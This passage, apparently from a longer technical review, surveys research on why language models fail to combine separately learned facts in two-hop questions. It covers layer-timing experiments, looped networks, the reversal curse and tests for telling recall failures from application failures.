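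All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and answered most combined questions correctly when they could write out the name of the intermediate entity. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance. The two open models failed even by a more sensitive measure, giving the correct city no more probability than a city picked at random from the other answers. The researchers also tried to force the network to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, and to represent the intermediate entity partway through, but neither helped.

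Llama 3 8B did better on combined questions, scoring above chance, when both facts were in the same training document or both were in the prompt. The same-document result is weaker evidence of combining, because a document that mentions Russ and later Showing can teach the model to link the two directly. Accuracy also fell back to chance when the training documents included facts about ten other couples between the two relevant facts.

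Balesni and colleagues then replaced one of the invented facts with a real one. They taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, and asked who created her favourite language. The model had to know from pre-training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it stated the new facts correctly more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. Without writing out its reasoning, it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that combined the two.

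A shortcut can't explain this, since the invented people don't appear in the pre-training data and the new training material never linked them to the answers. But the model got only 20% right, about a third of the roughly 64% it would have got if it had combined every pair of facts it could recall.

The first version of the paper claimed that language models lack a general ability to combine separately learned facts without writing anything down. The researchers withdrew that claim, and the current version concludes that models can do this, but that their success depends heavily on how they learned the facts. The researchers can't yet explain why a single fact from pre-training makes such a difference. So experiments on newly taught facts may underestimate how well a model combines the facts it learned in pre-training, just as questions about famous people may overestimate it.

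### Measurements on newer models

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested a wider range of models in 2025. They showed a model ten examples of an input and its correct output, such as a book title and its author's birth year, and then gave it a new input instead of asking a question in a sentence. They also included tasks that don't depend on facts about the world, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

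| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, with reasoning | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 31% |

The figures are averages over four tasks with 100 examples each. Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement slowed with size, and the gap did not shrink between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter version. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, so their results don't measure latent composition. They show that the gap can persist even when a model can write out the intermediate step. The researchers hesitate to explain o4-mini's large improvement because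 OpenAI doesn't publish the model's design and it may also use external tools.

GPT-4o's gap was 49% in Khandelwal and Pavlick's 2025 study, whereas its 7.6% success rate in the earlier study by Yang and colleagues implies a gap of about 92%. The two studies asked very different questions. Only two of the four tasks in the 2025 study used facts about the world. One of these asked for the capital of the country where a park is located, so its bridge entity was a country, the type with which GPT-4o did best in the earlier study. Khandelwal and Pavlick also didn't remove questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. Any figure for how well GPT-4o combines facts depends on which facts it has to combine.

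The most recent measurements come from Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, who wrote 967 questions that each take four steps to answer. For one question, a model has to identify the author of the play *Candida* (Bernard Shaw), his country of citizenship (Ireland), the number of three-member committees that a group of seven can form (35), and the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968 (Fine Gael). Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing would get 25% right.

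OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 49.2% of the questions right without written reasoning and 70.8% with it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 55.4% without it and 73.1% with it. Both companies have since released newer models.

Gu and colleagues also asked each step separately, giving the model the answers to the earlier steps. GPT-5.4 was right on about 86%, 87%, 85% and 66% of the four steps. Multiplying these gives 42%, which is lower than its 49.2% on the full questions, so the averages don't show any trouble combining the steps. But on the individual questions for which a model had every step right, accuracy without written reasoning averaged only about 60% across the models, a gap of about 40 points. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 21.9 points. Some of the remaining gap may come from lucky guesses, since the single steps were also multiple choice, and a model that guessed a step correctly might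 not recall it when answering the full question.

Written reasoning helped less when the model was missing some of the facts. For questions where it got three of the four steps wrong, the improvement was close to zero. Writing out the steps helps a model combine facts it knows but doesn't supply missing ones.

### When the facts are in the prompt

A model can fail to combine facts even when it doesn't have to recall them. Meng and colleagues gave Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, two documents that together contained the answer to a question. They had first removed any question that the models could answer with only one document. They tested five languages, sometimes keeping the question and both documents in one language and sometimes mixing languages.

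In up to 18% of the questions Gemma got wrong, it had answered both parts correctly. This is a share of errors, not of known pairs, so it can't be compared directly with the gaps above. The 18% came from questions where everything was in Chinese. With documents in mixed languages, the share was at most 11%. In the study, accuracy was lower overall when the languages were mixed, particularly when the document with the final answer was in a different language from the question, but failures to combine the two parts made up a smaller share of those errors.

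The opposite pattern was also common. When Gemma correctly answered Chinese questions with documents in other languages, it had failed to identify the bridge entity in 33% of cases, compared with 7% for English questions with English documents. A model can therefore answer a two-hop question correctly without being able to state the intermediate fact when asked. The researchers found that the first document still affected these answers, so Gemma seems to have used information from it without being able to name the person or thing it described.

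They then tried to repair the failures to combine facts. Telling Gemma to think step by step helped only partly. Giving it the two sub-questions in order and then asking the full question again raised its average score on the failed questions from 7.16% to 39.77%, measured by word overlap with the correct answers. Any second attempt should improve the score somewhat, because the questions were chosen from the model's failures. The method also requires someone to break the question into parts first, so the researchers use it only to diagnose the failure.

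Writing out every step correctly isn't always enough either. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) collected 2,598 answers with written reasoning from two Qwen3 models and Mistral's small model Ministral 3. The prompts contained all the evidence the models needed. Human annotators checked whether each step followed from the evidence and earlier steps, and whether the reasoning as a whole addressed the question and led to the final answer.

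In 7.0% of the cases where every step was sound, the reasoning as a whole still failed. In 51 of these 145 failures, the model answered a different question from the one in the prompt, and in 25 it stopped before establishing the answer. In the other 69, it reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave a different one. One question asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960, and that Jewison was born first, but it gave *Please Give* as its final answer.

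## Why facts stored in a network fail to combine

Suppose a model is asked when the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born and has to answer without writing anything down first. It has to find John Boyne and then his birth year in a single pass through its layers. Information only moves from earlier layers to later ones, so the model has to be able to retrieve the year in the layers after the point where it finds Boyne. If it can retrieve the year only in earlier layers, it can answer when the question names Boyne but not when the question identifies him only by his book.

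### Following a question through the layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this account on six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. One prompt was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 such prompts and, for each model, removed those it could still complete when part of the prompt was missing, such as the song's name. They then compared prompts that the model completed correctly with prompts where it stated both facts but got the combination wrong.

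To find out when a model identifies John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine", researchers copied its internal state at the word "Imagine" after a given layer. They pasted this state into another prompt, a list of names with short descriptions, in place of the last name. If the model went on to describe Lennon, the copied state contained enough information to identify him. This worked for 41% to 78% of the prompts, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. It worked mostly with states from early layers. When Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity (Lennon in this example) first appeared around layer 8 on average. The final answer first appeared around layer 17, at the last word of the prompt. In between, information passed from the song title to the last word, mostly in the middle layers.

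In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 when the model answered correctly and around layer 12 when it failed. When the entity appears later, fewer layers remain for the second lookup. But the delay was smaller in three of the other models, and in the remaining two the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures, so timing may explain some failures but probably not all.

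In their main experiment, they recorded the network's internal state at a late layer, then ran the same prompt again with that state inserted at an earlier layer. The half-finished computation then passed again through layers that could retrieve facts. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on which word's state they moved.

Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if any pair of a later and an earlier layer gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. Nobody knows in advance which pair will work, so they don't consider the procedure a practical way to answer questions. However, it added no new facts to the network, so its successes are good evidence that many failures come from where in the network a lookup takes place.

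### Storing the same fact twice

A computer program could store each fact once and consult the same table for both steps of a two-step question. An ordinary network can't go back to an earlier layer, so it may need one copy of a fact for the first step and another, in later layers, for the second. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* by measuring how much information a network has to store.

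Suppose there are 1,000 people, each with 17 relationships, such as a mother and a boss, which makes 17,000 facts. It takes about 10 bits to pick out one person from 1,000, so storing every fact once takes about 170,000 bits and storing every fact twice takes about 340,000. A network that memorised the answer to every two-hop question, such as who is the boss of Bob's mother, would have to store 289,000 answers, or about 2.9 million bits. Earlier research found that a fully trained network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the size a network needs to learn all the answers suggests which of these three methods it uses.

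Johnston and colleagues trained small networks, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, on questions about up to 250,000 invented people. Storing each fact twice explained the results much better than the other two methods did. When the networks could write out the intermediate person, the results were closer to what storing each fact once would produce. The measurement is rough because the networks held only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, not 2.

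In another test, which is easier to interpret, the researchers trained the networks on every fact as a single question but kept certain facts out of the second step of all two-hop training questions. The networks then couldn't use those facts in the second step. They also couldn't use facts in the first step if the researchers had kept them out of that step. They could answer new two-hop questions if each fact had appeared in the same step of other two-hop questions. So learning to state a fact wasn't enough for the networks to use it in either step.

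The evidence for two copies is indirect because Johnston and colleagues couldn't find the intermediate person in the networks' internal states, even in networks that combined facts successfully.

Having each fact in a suitable layer is not enough either. Balesni and colleagues point out that if the order of the layers were the only obstacle, models should answer about half of two-hop questions, because the first fact would lie in an earlier layer than the second about half the time. Their models did no better than chance on entirely invented facts, even when the two facts were forced into the right order.

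### What later layers learn from single facts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation for why stored facts fail to combine. They trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, each with 20 relations to other entities. The facts were written entirely in symbols so that outside knowledge couldn't help. The training data included every fact on its own, plus 273,600 two-hop combinations built from only 95% of the facts, the "practised" ones. The other 2,000 "unpractised" facts appeared only on their own.

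When the network had practised combining each of two facts with others, it learned to answer new combinations of them perfectly. Later in training, it also scored over 80% when the first fact was unpractised and the second was practised. But when the second fact was unpractised, it scored close to zero, even after 3.5 million training steps. If the Boyne question worked the same way, the network would need practice combining Boyne's birth year with other facts, but not his authorship of the novel.

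To see why the first fact needs no practice, Zhang and colleagues looked at how the network represents the bridge entity, which it had usually identified by layer 5. They replaced the network's internal state at that point with a state taken from another fact about the same entity. This is like reaching Boyne through a different novel and then asking when he was born. Early in training, the replacement usually made the answer wrong. Later, the network answered correctly, first with states from practised facts and then with states from unpractised ones. These improvements coincided with those on the two kinds of question it learned to answer. The network had come to represent an entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it.

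The later layers have to look up the second fact, but single-fact questions teach them only to output a fact that has already been found. When the question is "When was John Boyne born?", the early layers can find 1971, and the later layers only have to turn it into the output. Zhang and colleagues could predict the network's final state on single facts almost perfectly by applying a linear formula to its state at layer 5. The formula worked much less well for two-hop questions, where the later layers still had a lookup to do. When they blocked attention to the entity in layers 6 to 8, accuracy changed little on single facts but fell to nearly zero on two-hop questions.

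Training on a single fact teaches a network's later layers to output an answer that the network has already found. A two-hop question requires those layers to find an answer themselves, which they learn to do only for facts that appeared in training as the second step of a two-hop question.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training layers 6 to 8 further on the unpractised facts. They supplied these facts as internal states like those the network produces midway through a two-hop question, and did not train on any two-hop questions that used them. The network then became substantially more accurate on the questions it had failed.

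### Running the same layers twice

A looped architecture does not need this extra training. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so each question passes through the same four layers twice. A lookup that the network learns from single facts in the first pass is then also available in the second.

The second pass must also be able to use the bridge entity in the form the first pass produces. In the ordinary network, the internal state for the bridge entity at layer 5 had a similarity of about zero to the state for the same entity when the question named it directly, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction. In the looped network, the similarity was 0.81. Because both passes use the same weights, training pushes the network towards one format for both the entities it has read and those it has worked out.

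| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network, symbols | Looped network, symbols | Looped network, sentences from Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near 0% | 84% | 66% |

The table gives results for GPT-2-type networks. A looped Llama-type network scored only 54% on symbols when both facts were unpractised. An appendix also gives lower scores for the looped network on symbols, about 80% in the second row and 60% in the last. Looping clearly helps when the second fact is unpractised, but exactly how much is uncertain.

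A looped network can also fail to combine facts. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks on single facts about two separate groups of 500 entities, but on two-hop sentences about only one group. A plain looped network never scored above 1.2% on two-hop questions about the other group, and neither did an ordinary eight-layer network.

One likely reason is that Zhang and Chen's training data had only two to four two-hop sentences for each fact in the first group, while Zhang and colleagues had about seven for each practised fact. Zhang and Chen cite two other studies in which looped networks succeeded with about seven and thirteen. They also withheld whole entities from two-hop training, whereas the researchers in the experiment with 2,000 entities withheld individual facts, so an entity with an unpractised fact would usually have practised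 ones too.

Zhang and Chen then designed looped networks that carry the bridge entity from the first pass to the second more directly, by converting the network's prediction of the entity back into the form of an ordinary input word. They trained three versions to predict only the answer to each question, and two of them ended with at least 96% accuracy on the withheld group in every run.

However, developers train language models to predict every word, which makes the task harder. After "the mother of Anna's", the network has to predict the next word, which could be "boss" or "birthplace", but to answer the question it also has to work out who Anna's mother is. One of the two successful versions does both at the same position, and its accuracy fell to 1% or less when it had to predict every word. The other version separates the two jobs, and its accuracy peaked at 78% on average, then fell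 to 49% by the end of training.

During the decline, the network still recalled the single facts perfectly and found the bridge entity for most questions, but it could no longer do the second lookup for the withheld entities. Zhang and Chen changed the training targets so that the network couldn't gain by learning accidental word frequencies in the training set. This raised the peak to 93%, but the decline still happened, and they can't explain it. Controlled experiments often train networks only on answers, as Johnston and colleagues did, so their results may overstate how well ordinary language models would learn to combine facts.

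### Whether the training text contains combinations

Someone improving a standard language model can't change its architecture, but they can change its training text. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus a friend and an enemy. A two-hop question might ask when Zinedine's closest friend was born.

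The researchers divided the people into an exposed group and an isolated group, keeping each person in the same group as their friends and enemies. They trained a small GPT-2-style network from scratch on everyone's biographies, each written in five wordings. They added text that combined facts about two people, but only for the exposed group. Then they fine-tuned the network on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the isolated group.

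Without the added text, the network answered 97% of single questions about isolated people but only 1% of two-hop questions. The best of nine formats for the added text raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for exposed people who were not in the fine-tuning data, but two-hop accuracy for isolated people stayed at 1% to 2% in all nine. In the training run that reached 76%, single-question accuracy for isolated people was lower, at 82%, but still far above their two-hop accuracy.

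Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the added text. Sentences that named the friend who linked the two facts gave only 2% accuracy for exposed people when used on their own. Sentences that left out the friend's name, as the test questions do, gave 54% in ordinary English and 71% in a bare database format. Combining several formats gave the highest accuracy.

Such sentences can state a combined fact, for example that Zinedine's closest friend was born on a certain date. The network may therefore have stored some combinations whole instead of learning to combine facts. The results on three-hop questions support this, since accuracy was 1% to 2% even for exposed people. Karmim and colleagues also conclude that the added text probably taught associations about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts.

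Larger networks, up to 774 million parameters, did no better on isolated people without the added text. Even the largest of these is tiny by current standards, and the researchers leave open whether real documents, which often mention related facts together, provide the necessary exposure. There is some evidence that they do. Models did much better when the bridge entity was a country than when it was a year. Yang and colleagues suspected that a difference in exposure was the cause, and the experiments on invented people show that exposure could produce a gap that large.

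### Facts stored in one direction

A network can also fail to use a fact because it learned the fact in only one direction. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on many sentences like "The owner of the Copper Kettle bakery is Ada Finch", always with the bakery first. The model learns to say who owns the Copper Kettle, but if someone asks which bakery Ada Finch owns, it may do no better than guessing. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described this failure in 2023 and called it the reversal curse.

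Training adjusts the weights so that "the Copper Kettle" leads to "Ada Finch", but nothing in these sentences requires the reverse. Many famous facts don't show the problem because training data contains them in both orders.

The direction in which a fact is stored affects two-hop questions too. To say which street Ada Finch's bakery is on, the model has to get from her name to the bakery, the Copper Kettle. A researcher who had only asked who owns the Copper Kettle would record that the model knows the fact, then blame its wrong answer on a failure to combine the facts. Written reasoning wouldn't help much, because the model can't write down a step it can't retrieve. Running the same layers twice wouldn't help either, since both passes would contain the fact in the same direction. A researcher can rule this out by asking for each fact in the direction the combined question requires.

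### Writing new facts in a usable form

Fine-tuning can also leave a new fact in a form that the model can state but not use. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught changed facts to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for example that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. The models then stated the new facts 97% to 100% of the time. Shi also asked questions that required combining a new fact with one the models already knew from pre-training, such as who is the head of state of that person's country.

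After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered about 30% of these questions correctly, compared with between 51% and 54% of the corresponding questions with their original facts. Many wrong answers were the new fact itself, such as "Japan" in reply to a question about a head of state.

Shi found that a model looks up facts about the bridge entity from its middle layers onwards. Ordinary fine-tuning had taught the models to produce "Japan" at the end of the computation, but in the layers that matter for the second lookup, the internal state for "the person's country" was no closer to the model's representation of Japan than before fine-tuning.

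To check that this caused the failures, Shi recorded a model's internal state while it read a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan", and inserted that state at the right place in the two-hop question. This raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 54% in versions of Qwen2.5 that had learned the new facts by different fine-tuning methods, without changing the weights. The models could still do the second lookup if they received the bridge entity in a suitable form.

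Shi's method trains for this form directly. While the model learns the new sentence, an extra training objective makes its internal state at the end of "the country of citizenship of [that person]" resemble its state when it reads about Japan. Another objective keeps the corresponding states for other people unchanged. The three models then answered 71%, 62% and 63% of the two-hop questions correctly, more than they had with facts from their original training.

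Shi also tried the method on the test by Balesni and colleagues in which one fact is invented and the other is real. Without written reasoning, Llama 3 8B scored 49% with the method, compared with 17% after ordinary fine-tuning. The best it could have done was about 67%, its score when the question named the real entity directly.

The method still damages other knowledge. The models kept only 46% to 66% of the similar facts about other people that they had answered correctly before, compared with 26% to 42% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the results offer an explanation for why a model can learn a sentence perfectly without being able to use it in further reasoning. The looped networks support this explanation, since they also succeeded when the bridge entity reached the second lookup in a form similar to a name's in the question.

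### When both facts are in the prompt

If the problem is where and how a network stores facts, putting both facts in the prompt should remove it. Attention can move information from the prompt in any layer, so the network wouldn't need a second copy in its weights. Karmim and colleagues say that failures to combine stored facts don't extend to facts in the prompt, but they cite earlier papers for this and didn't test it. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B scored above chance when the prompt contained both facts.

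Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models have much more trouble with this. He trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch, each on one or two trillion tokens. Some were transformers, the standard attention-based design, and the others were linear models, which compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size. In his short test, three sentences give the birth years of three people, three more each say that a new person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the question asks for the birth year of one of the new people. Picking one of the three years at random would be right 33.3% of the time.

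Nearly all the models scored within five points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu interleaved the sentences with 500 tokens of unrelated text. All the models found a single birth year in a short prompt with at least 99.1% accuracy, so they weren't failing to read the sentences. Results were similar for other attributes, such as cities, and for other wordings.

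Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pre-training, while Balesni and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 8B that Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Pre-training also differed in length, since Meta trained the similar Llama 3.1 8B on about fifteen times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu used. Scoring above chance is also a much weaker result than answering reliably, since a model that got half of Allen-Zhu's questions right would be above chance but still unreliable.

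Allen-Zhu's results are strong evidence that a model can find each fact in the prompt without being able to combine them. They don't show that today's much larger chat models fail at the same task. A model's later layers can consult the prompt, but they have to learn to do so in training. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of reasoning over the prompt early in pre-training, because he thinks the skill may be hard to add afterwards.

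Researchers sometimes put facts in the prompt to rule out recall failure as the cause of a model's mistakes. With a small model that has only been pre-trained, this doesn't isolate the problem they want to study, because the model may be unable to combine even facts given in the prompt.

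## Telling a failure to recall from a failure to apply

When a model gets a task wrong, it may never have learned a fact that the task depends on. It may also have stored the fact but been unable to produce it in that situation, which is a recall failure. Or it may be able to produce the fact on request but not use it in its answer, which is an application failure. More training text or a larger model can supply a missing fact, but neither necessarily helps a model that can't retrieve or apply a fact it has already stored.

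### A procedure for one wrong answer

A researcher can narrow down the cause with four tests. Each needs several attempts, because one answer to one question may be luck.

| Test | If the model gets it right | If the model gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the fact directly | The model has stored the fact and can produce it for this question | The model lacks the fact, or this question doesn't bring it out |
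| Ask in other wordings, and in the direction the task needs | Recall is probably not the problem, so the model may not have noticed that the fact mattered, or may have misapplied it | The model can't reach the fact from where the task starts |
| Supply the beginning of the answer | The model has probably stored the fact, unless the cue gave the answer away | The model may lack the fact, or the cue may be too weak |
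| Put the fact in the prompt and repeat the task | The model can apply the fact once it has it | The model can't apply the fact, or something else in the task defeats it |

Suppose someone asks a model for a playlist by the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. The band was Oasis, but the model lists songs by the Stone Roses. When a researcher asks where Oasis played their first gig, the model answers "the Boardwalk" every time. This doesn't establish that the model failed to apply a fact it could recall, because the playlist request required it to recall the band from the venue, and the researcher only tested whether it could recall the venue from the band.

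However, the direct question asked for the club given the band, while the task required recalling the band given the club. So the researcher asks, in three wordings, which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and the model always answers "the Stone Roses". The playlist now looks less like an application failure, because the model used the band it would have named if asked.

Next, the researcher starts the model's answer with the letter "O", and the model completes it as "Oasis". This suggests that the model has stored a link from the club to the band but has trouble retrieving it, though a model that hadn't stored this link might also guess Oasis from the letter and the city. Finally, the researcher adds "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" to the original request, and the model lists Oasis songs. The model most likely couldn't recall the fact in the direction the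 task needed.

If the model had named Oasis in the second test, the researcher would have had to look for the fault in a step after recall. If it had still listed Stone Roses songs when the prompt included the fact, that would have been good evidence of an application failure.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

Recall failures are common even in strong models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had encoded a fact (stored it in its weights), they gave it the article up to just before the answer, typically about 100 words, and let it continue. In a second task, they replaced the last sentence of that text with a direct question. They counted the fact as encoded if the model, without reasoning first, was right in more than half of its eight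 attempts at either task.

They then removed the article and asked four questions, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse, with the questions in each pair worded differently. They counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered each of the four correctly. This sorts facts into those the model hasn't encoded, those it has encoded but can't recall, and those it recalls, either immediately or only after reasoning. For a small remaining group of facts, the model failed both encoding tasks but answered correctly after reasoning, perhaps by working the facts out from others.

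The strongest models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without reasoning first, and 11–12% with reasoning. Larger models mostly improved at encoding facts. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts the model hadn't encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share it had encoded but couldn't recall grew.

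Part of this gap may come from the scoring rule, which requires success on one of two tasks for encoding but on all four questions for knowledge. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six, independently. It would be scored as encoding 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) but knowing only 66% (0.9⁴), even though all six were equally hard. Real results on six questions about one fact aren't independent, so this doesn't estimate the true error, but the 26–34% shouldn't be read as the chance that a model fails a single question.

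Comparisons between kinds of fact are safer, because the same rule applies to every fact. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but 63.3% of the rare ones. A wrong answer about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that a strong model lacks the fact.

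Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the questions followed the order of the original text and 74% when they reversed it. Wording mattered much less, with no significant effect in 104 statistical tests by Calderon and colleagues. Those tests compared overall results, so a model might still recall a particular fact under one wording and not another. But if a researcher can ask only one extra question, reversing the direction is the better choice.

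In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than the others. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. However, a model could also answer these questions using only the direction it learned from the text. If Oasis is one of four bands listed, the model can recall each band's first venue and choose the band whose venue matches the question.

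In models trained to reason, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts it hadn't encoded. The gains were largest where recall was weakest, and reasoning cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2. It is surprising that reasoning helps, because each question concerns a single fact, with nothing to combine. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. It may also let the model propose candidates and check them, as it could with a list of options.

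### Supplying the first piece of the answer

A person with a name on the tip of their tongue can often produce it after hearing its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models of up to 72 billion parameters a similar cue by starting each reply with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue. They chose the first token because a model is least certain there, and later tokens mostly complete what the first one began. Their main results exclude one-token answers, since the cue would be the whole answer.

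On three sets of English trivia and search questions, the cue corrected between 22% and 49% of a model's errors. For Llama 3.1 70B, it corrected 47% of errors but made 4% of the correct answers wrong. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue still corrected 40% to 50% of them in all but the three weakest models. A random token in the same place lowered accuracy by about 23 points on average, and a plausible but wrong first token also lowered it, so the benefit didn't come simply from having the reply started for the model.

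However, the correct token can also help a model guess the answer. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without knowing anything about the 1900 Games. Sok and colleagues therefore checked whether the models could reach the same answers without a cue. They had two Llama models reason through each question 16 times and counted a question as solvable if any attempt succeeded. The cue corrected 60% of the 8-billion-parameter model's errors on solvable questions and 27% of its errors on the other questions, compared with 61% and 34% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

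The overlap suggests that many of the corrected errors were recall failures, but one success in 16 attempts is a lenient standard, because a model that guesses among a few plausible cities will often name the right one at least once. Calderon and colleagues required a model to be right in most of its attempts and tested separately whether it had encoded the fact.

A second control tested guessing more directly. Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about places, and cued each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's. They used only questions where the correct token wasn't among the model's likely choices, and they matched the two tokens by the probability the model had given them. Both cues changed the model's answer at similar rates, 74% of the time for the right token and 78% for the wrong one in Llama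 3.1 8B. So whether a model follows a cue is weak evidence of what it knows.

The models continued more confidently after the correct token in 60–67% of cases, compared with about half for a model with no relevant information. This is good evidence that they had some information about many answers they failed to give, but the advantage is too small to settle any one case. In the Oasis example, a researcher could start the reply with "O" or with "J", for Joy Division, and compare the model's confidence after each letter. If the model were more confident after "O", that would make a recall failure more likely but wouldn't prove it.

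### The same facts with more to work out

Measuring application requires varying how much of it a question demands while keeping the required facts the same. Ordinary exam questions don't allow this, because those that need more thought usually need different knowledge too. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) started from 243 Korean exam questions and had GPT-5.5 list the facts behind each one, including those needed to reject the wrong options. GPT-5.5 then wrote harder questions meant to rely only on the listed facts. In a trial, 20.4% of the questions written without the list needed outside knowledge, compared with 1.9% of those written with it.

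Automatic checks and human review left 287 questions at two levels, based on 165 of the original questions. The easier ones involve a single rule, and the model has to judge whether the case meets its condition. In the harder ones, two or more rules seem to fit, and the model has to decide which one governs the case. Eight models answered each question on its own, then with three of the underlying facts in the prompt, and finally with those facts plus statements about how they apply. The table gives average accuracy for three groups of models.

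| Models | Level | Question only | With the facts | With the facts and how they apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE, A.X K1 and Solar Open (Korean) | One rule | 49.1% | 86.8% | 92.7% |
| | Competing rules | 37.0% | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5 | One rule | 70.5% | 92.9% | 96.8% |
| | Competing rules | 64.6% | 81.1% | 87.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | One rule | 91.7% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
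| | Competing rules | 87.1% | 91.9% | 95.7% |

With competing rules, the Korean models made about 63 errors per 100 questions. Providing the facts removed about 31 of these errors, adding statements about application removed another 14, and 19 remained. Even the best models made a few errors when given the facts.

Most questions at the two levels came from different sources, so the levels differ in subject as well as in difficulty. Only 30 exam questions had versions at both levels. On these, no model did better with competing rules than with one rule. The difference was statistically significant only for A.X K1, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% at both levels. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, had answered wrongly. GPT-5.5 wrote all the questions, which may favour GPT-6.1 Sol because OpenAI made both models.

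One of A.X K1's errors illustrates an application failure. An analyst seals fire debris in a metal container, with a piece of activated carbon hanging above the debris, and sets the container in a hot water bath. The analyst then puts the carbon in solvent and tests the liquid for accelerant, the fuel that helped start the fire. The question is which method recovered the accelerant, and the answer is adsorption, because the carbon captured the vapour.

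A.X K1 recalled what each of the four methods was and recognised that the carbon had adsorbed the vapour. But it chose the headspace method, which samples the gas above the debris, because the vapour had been collected there. With definitions of all four methods in the prompt, it switched to solvent extraction, which was also wrong. It answered correctly only when the prompt added that the method depends on how the vapour was recovered, not where, and that trapping vapour on a material such as carbon is still adsorption even if the analyst later moves it into a solvent.

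That last addition almost gives away the answer, so A.X K1's success with it mainly shows that the model can follow an explicit rule. A.X K1 may also have lacked some of the knowledge it needed, since an expert would count the rule for choosing between methods as knowledge. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) treats retrieving facts and reasoning with them as two ends of a continuum, because most tasks require both.

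### When supplying the facts is not enough

Even when missing facts are part of the problem, supplying them may change little. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,800 multiple-choice questions that depend on a complete set of items without listing it. One question, for example, requires a model to classify all 88 official constellations, count each group and compare the totals. A model can fail because it doesn't know the whole set (completeness), doesn't recognise that the question requires the set (awareness), or makes mistakes in sorting, counting or comparing (application).

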